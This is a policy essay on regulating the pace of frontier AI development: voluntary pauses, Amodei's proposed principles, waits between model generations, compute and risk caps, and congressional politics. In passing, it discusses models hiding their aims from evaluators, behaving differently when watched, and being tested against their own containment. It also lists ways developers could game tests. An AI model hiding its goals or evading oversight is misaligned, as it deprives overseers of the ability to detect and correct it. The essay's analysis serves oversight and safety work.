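In 2026, developers voluntarily delayed particular models and training runs by weeks or months, and used some of that time to fix serious security flaws. No company has yet matched a rival's slowdown. OpenAI paused training after its own accidents, and its November proposal did not include a waiting period like Anthropic's.

A company is most likely to keep holding back when the delay is short compared with its lead, or when it can see its rivals holding back too. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such costs. Reports from evaluators could reduce the uncertainty, but only about companies that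 give them access, and Meta has already rejected an industry-wide slowdown. The closer the danger seems, the more a developer would gain by continuing while others stopped.

It also matters who decides when a pause ends. OpenAI restarted training when it judged its own systems secure, and Anthropic will do the same in January. A company under pressure can lower its standard without fully admitting it, even to itself. The company could prevent this by publishing its conditions for restarting in advance and letting an evaluator confirm that it had met them.

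Neither Amodei nor Anthropic claims that voluntary measures are enough. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes the goal of making AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law".

Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test than the delay was, because the company chose to wait when its newest models were about to go on sale and investors were eager to buy its shares. If a rival releases a much stronger model over the winter and Anthropic still extends the delay because its security isn't ready, that would be good evidence that developers can restrain themselves under competition. If Anthropic starts on time and publishes no criteria, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it had finished the security work or given in to competitive pressure.

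## What binding rules could do

If Anthropic starts training its next model in January before its security is ready, it won't break any law, and its rivals know that. A binding rule would change what each company can expect from the others. As in Gan's model, a company that delays loses nothing to its rivals if they all have to delay, and it doesn't need to trust them as long as it expects the government to enforce the rule. Amodei makes a similar case from the public's point of view. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he thinks one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

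A binding rule works only if breaking it costs a company more than it earns. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue, at October's annual rate of $81 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. A company that could get three months ahead by skipping a test might pay either fine, so the power to stop a model matters more than the size of the fine.

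### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles he wants in a federal law. The table draws on UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). The last column is an assessment of where each principle is weakest.

| Principle | What the law would require | Who would check | A likely way round it |
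|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, uses it internally or sells it, and public reports of serious incidents | Independent auditors | Write one report for the law and work from another |
| Testing and auditing | Tests for loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and threats to national security | Government agencies or licensed private testers | Train the model to do well on the known tests |
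| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's for independent experts | The evaluators, from government or licensed organisations | Keep sensitive work away from them |
| Speed limit on RSI | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve later ones | An agency that could extend the wait | Label capability research as safety work |
| Pacing | A cap on computing power for AI research, or a ban on passing capability thresholds without better safeguards | An agency that sets the thresholds | Gain capability in ways the limit doesn't measure |

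Binding rules could let the government block a model's training or internal use, as well as its sale, if it found the risk to the public unacceptable. The laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly leave training and internal use unregulated.

It also goes further than a bill that Anthropic drafted a month earlier, in October. That bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). A company that lets AI take over training its own successors isn't releasing anything, and it would be hard to prove that 50 people were in imminent danger. The bill would therefore not have covered the decision that Kaplan described.

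A testing law also has to settle whether developers must wait when testing runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built around mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A government could therefore weaken the rule by leaving CAISI short of staff. If developers had to wait instead, the same shortage would delay every new model. Anthropic alone launched new models three times between September and November, so the agency would need to be well funded under either rule. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

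The law would probably do most by strengthening the evaluators' position. Anthropic and OpenAI give them access voluntarily, and a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's website points out that a company can narrow that access as soon as a finding might stop a training run. Banks can't turn their examiners away, and Amodei suggests bank supervision as a model, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*.

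Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". If Congress required a 60-day wait, California could still require 90. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. thezvi agrees about frontier safety but would let Congress override the states on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the common parts of existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. That would be quicker to draft, but those laws mostly require disclosure and don't limit how fast companies develop AI. A floor matters most if Congress passes a weak law, because states could still pass stricter ones.

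### What a wait between generations would gain

Amodei compares the 60 to 90 day wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running away. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already proposed a longer version in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.

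Suppose each new generation takes 180 days of research to build with today's model, and each model makes research twice as fast as the one before. During a wait, the company continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use. The table shows the day it would finish each generation.

| Generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
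| 2 | 270 | 300 | 315 | 360 |
| 3 | 315 | 375 | 405 | 495 |
| 4 | 338 | 420 | 450 | 585 |
| 5 | 349 | 450 | 495 | 653 |
| 6 | 354 | 473 | 518 | 698 |

Without a wait, the second to sixth generations all arrive within 84 days. A 60-day wait stretches that to 173 days and a 90-day wait to 203, so much of the extra time comes when the models are changing fastest. But the 60-day wait delays the sixth generation by only about four months, and the 90-day wait by a little over five. Both delays are less than half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The nine-month wait would delay the sixth generation by more than eleven months.

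If each model made research only 20% faster, reaching the sixth generation would take 718 days without a wait. A 60-day wait would add 50 days, and a 90-day wait about 75. The rule would have less effect in this case, but there would also be less runaway acceleration to slow.

The table also shows a gap in the rule. In the 60-day column, the company has three finished models on day 473 (the fourth, fifth and sixth) that it may not yet use for capability research. It built the last two with older models while the fourth was still waiting. So the wait doesn't guarantee 60 days to study each generation before the next one exists. If the law also stopped a company from finishing a new frontier model during its predecessor's wait, the sixth generation would arrive no earlier than day 555. The agency could get a similar result by using its power to extend the wait.

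Safety work is exempt, so during those weeks researchers could have the new model look for flaws in the company's security and attack its own containment. They could also compare its behaviour with its predecessor's on tasks where the two ought to agree. Outside evaluators could check whether it behaves differently when it has signs that someone is watching. Engineers would then need time to fix any problems that turned up.

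Sixty days is little time to find a model's hidden aims. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, and METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, although METR was measuring the company's pace rather than one model's aims. A model that hides its aims well might go undetected for 90 days too. The wait is most useful if the agency can extend it when evaluators find something they don't understand.

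A company could also dispute when the wait begins, because developers keep updating their models. A reader of the AI Futures proposal asked what would count as the end of training. If a company released a stronger version every few weeks and called each one a minor update, the wait might never apply. The law could prevent this by treating a version as new once it scored a set amount higher than the last version to complete a wait.

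### Rules on computing power and capability

Lifland and colleagues offer four options and suggest starting with the simplest, a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The nine-month lag is another. As an alternative to the lag, they propose two minimum shares, which would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. By Gan's arrival formula, this would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 33 months.

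Auditors with extensive access would check the shares, but they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. If it used that share to make its models more capable, its rivals would benefit too. This is a clever answer to the labelling problem that weakens Amodei's speed limit, although the published work would also reach foreign rivals.

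Limits on computing power go out of date. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, halving about every nine months, so a fixed cap set today would allow a much more capable model in three years. Percentage shares grow with the company. If total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a 5% share in 20 months will be as large as a 50% share is now. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure models' capability directly, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares as capability rises.

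Companies can also get more out of a model by giving it more computing power when it runs. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that this shift could profoundly affect AI governance, and that much depends on whether companies use the extra computing to serve customers or in training new models internally. A rule that counted only the computing power used in pretraining would miss both uses.

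Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward safety. A company with excellent safeguards could continue past a threshold, while a cap would hold it back as much as a careless rival. But Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, told Business Standard that the government can't block models above a threshold until there are ways to measure capability, and that Amodei concedes these are still in development. Desai is right about the present, which is a good reason to fund the measurements now and use simpler rules in the meantime, but not to give up on thresholds.

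The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version, in which the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move people and chips to new applications or safety work. This would place little burden on companies if the danger never arose. But the government would still have to detect when a company had passed a threshold, and in November METR and Anthropic could not agree about a threshold that Anthropic had written itself.

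The choice between these designs matters more when a foreign rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares several of them using a model of a leading country and a follower. If both countries race, the model puts the global probability of catastrophe at 80%. Minimum shares of the kind that Lifland and colleagues suggest lower it to 41%. A lag on research models raises it to 87%, even though the same lag makes the leader's own development safer. The model's inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest that a rule should not be judged only by its effects at home.

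### Capping the risk itself

The last option from Lifland and colleagues limits danger directly, while the other rules limit proxies for it. They think it would be the best system if a government could run it well. Each company would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside assessors would use these safety cases to estimate the risk, and the government would cap it at, for example, a 1% existential risk per company per month.

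A company could then choose how to stay under the limit. It might use a method that is easier to monitor but needs ten times as much computing power. In a race, no company could do this alone without falling behind. A company could also move quickly whenever it had strong evidence that the next step was safe.

A limit of 1% a month is not strict. If three companies each stayed at the limit and their risks were independent, the total chance of an existential catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months.

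Gan points out that the AI Futures Project's figures for such rules, a cut in the probability from 75% to about 40%, are its own judgments and not estimates from data. Gan also tries a lower pair, a cut from 25% to 10%. In both cases, the rules remove about 63% of the total hazard. Gan's model can't be used to confirm that figure, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the drop to 40%.

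The assessors would have an even harder job than the modellers. No instrument can show whether a company's risk this month is 0.2% or 5%, and two honest experts could give those two estimates for the same model. If companies chose and paid their own assessors, they would tend to hire the optimistic ones. The government could prevent that by assigning assessors and publishing their reasoning, but it couldn't make the estimates precise.

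A government might also promise more than it can deliver. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could guarantee both a cap on risk of roughly 1% a month and a delay of no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve that danger almost six times. Even with all of a company's computing power, they would need about three months for each halving, or 17 months in total. The takeoff would last at most 30 months, including the year's delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government could not keep both promises under any rule. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a government that adopts a cap needs to decide beforehand whether it would rather accept a longer delay or break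 the cap.

Gan finds that doing safety work first can make the promises easier to keep. In this scenario, a company's computing power quadruples in a year, so one that starts a year late can follow the original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can spend the first year and much of its later capacity on safety. One such policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers would get 13% less value from AI services over five years.

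### The case for stopping

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing AI development isn't enough. They have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Pacing works only if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer and somebody can tell when the safeguards are good enough. Supporters of a halt can fairly say that nobody has shown that either is possible. In their view, developers should stop by default until they prove that they can control a more capable system. A halt is also easier to check than most of the alternatives, because inspectors would look for any training of frontier models and wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research or agree on a percentage of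 risk.

Growing supplies of chips would undo much of the delay from a temporary halt. By Gan's formula, if companies stop capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff but keep buying chips, they can do research twice as fast when they restart. The takeoff then lasts 11 months instead of 18, so the halt delays the final model by only about five months. A government that wanted a full year's delay would have to restrict chips too, or limit the pace of research afterwards.

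The halt would still give researchers a year to work on safety, if the rules allowed it. In the simplest version from Lifland and colleagues, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers, which is easy to verify but leaves none for safety experiments. Gan also considers a pause that moves the freed computing power to safety research, which would be harder to police but would make much better use of the time. Under both versions, existing models would stay in use, and any danger they already pose would remain.

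A permanent ban would need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply before anyone had built it, so it would face the same measurement problem as Amodei's thresholds. It would also have to hold in other countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might not join it. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and Casar disagree mainly about what other countries would do. Otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely, which no treaty would settle.

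### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that suit it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that only firms with large legal teams could afford to comply with Amodei's plan, so the leading companies would write the rules and keep everyone else out.

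The worry is reasonable, but the speed limit is an odd choice for a company trying to protect itself. It would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, and would most restrict a developer that relies heavily on AI for its research, as Anthropic does. Depending on how Congress worded the rule, a trailing developer whose models didn't advance the frontier might not have to wait, and could use the time to catch up.

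Licensing and audits are more open to capture, because their costs are largely fixed and a newcomer reaching the frontier would have less revenue to cover them. Neely points out that a bill's definitions, its burden of proof and its rules on who may go to court often matter more than its headline. Anthropic had not published its October draft when it confirmed writing it. According to UA.News, the text then leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks that real capture tends to happen slowly and out of sight, while the argument about AI is public. The leak partly supports him, since Anthropic promised changes once other people could read the draft.

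Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who would have the power to shut it down. An administration could use that power to punish a company it disliked, or extract favours by threatening to use it. Lifland and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that their risk cap would be less robust to a malicious or incompetent government than simpler rules would, because estimating risk is subjective.

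Officials could do a lot of harm with an open-ended power to block any model whose risk they found unacceptable, and little with a fixed 60-day wait that applied to everyone. But a rule that leaves no room for judgement is easier to get round, as the arguments over what counts as a new model suggest. Anthropic's October draft dealt with the danger of an open-ended power by making the government go to a judge. Congress could also require written reasons, and make every block expire after a few months unless a court renewed it.

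### Work that moves out of reach

A law that covered only the models companies sell would encourage them to withhold their best ones. Developers already do this for months at a time, and an unreleased model can still build its successor. Rules on training and internal use would close most of the gap left by such a law, provided evaluators can see what developers are running.

A company might instead move its research abroad. Britain would currently be a fairly easy place to move it. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on internal deployment and training, and a power to order a halt.

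But frontier research is difficult to move. It needs huge data centres, which take time to build, and advanced chips, whose export the US government already controls. Congress could apply its rules to any developer that sells to Americans or uses those chips, wherever its researchers work. A few people could still leave to start a small laboratory in a country without rules, but they would be far behind for some time. Secret work at home is probably a more serious problem than moving abroad, because it needs no new buildings and nobody outside would see it.

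### What the new Congress could pass

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours*. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
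| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Winning over four Republican senators looks achievable. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have both pushed for action on AI, and in 2025 nearly every Senate Republican voted against the ban on state AI laws. Trump's veto is a much bigger obstacle. He spoke in Shenzhen of "moderate regulations", so there is some chance he would sign a mild bill, but he has never supported a limit on how fast AI is developed.

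Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He doesn't name the pollsters, but his figure of 67% who think AI is advancing too quickly is close to the 64% in September's AP-NORC survey. Neither result shows that people would base their vote on the issue, and Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the voters' backlash.

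He thinks some measures could attract 70 or more senators, enough to override a veto if the House agreed. The most likely are tighter export controls and a duty to protect models from theft. There are weaker signs of support for incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protections. These measures would help, but none would slow a company down. The duty to protect models might come closest to doing so, if a company had to meet it before training anything more powerful.

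Congress can also attach provisions to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin's first choice is more money for CAISI, which would deal with the staffing problem that any testing law would face. Committees can hold hearings without the president's agreement, and could ask company staff under oath which models their company is training, how much computing power it uses and whether it has left embarrassing safety results unpublished. Legislators would need much of that information to write a sensible threshold.

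Lifland and colleagues believe the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader on the AI Futures Project's site disagrees, because no existing statute mentions training runs or limits on capability. The Supreme Court has refused to let the president impose peacetime tariffs under an emergency powers law, and the Defense Production Act exists mainly to increase production, not limit it. The reader expects that even with a new statute, an agency would need 12 to 24 months to write its rules, and companies could then sue.

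If Congress passed a law in mid-2027, those rules would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher sooner, by March 2028. Congress has moved much faster in emergencies, passing major laws within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and at the start of the pandemic. Wiblin guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack will change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can overrule him. He wants people to draft good legislation before then, because panicked legislators will use whatever text is ready.

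The delay is also a reason to prefer simple rules. Congress could write a 60-day wait and a definition of the models it covers directly into a statute, which could take effect within weeks. A cap on risk needs trained assessors, agreed methods and an agency to supervise them, and none of these exist yet. Wiblin wants California to legislate until Congress acts. Most of the leading American developers are headquartered there, so a state law could bind much of the industry unless a federal law blocked it.
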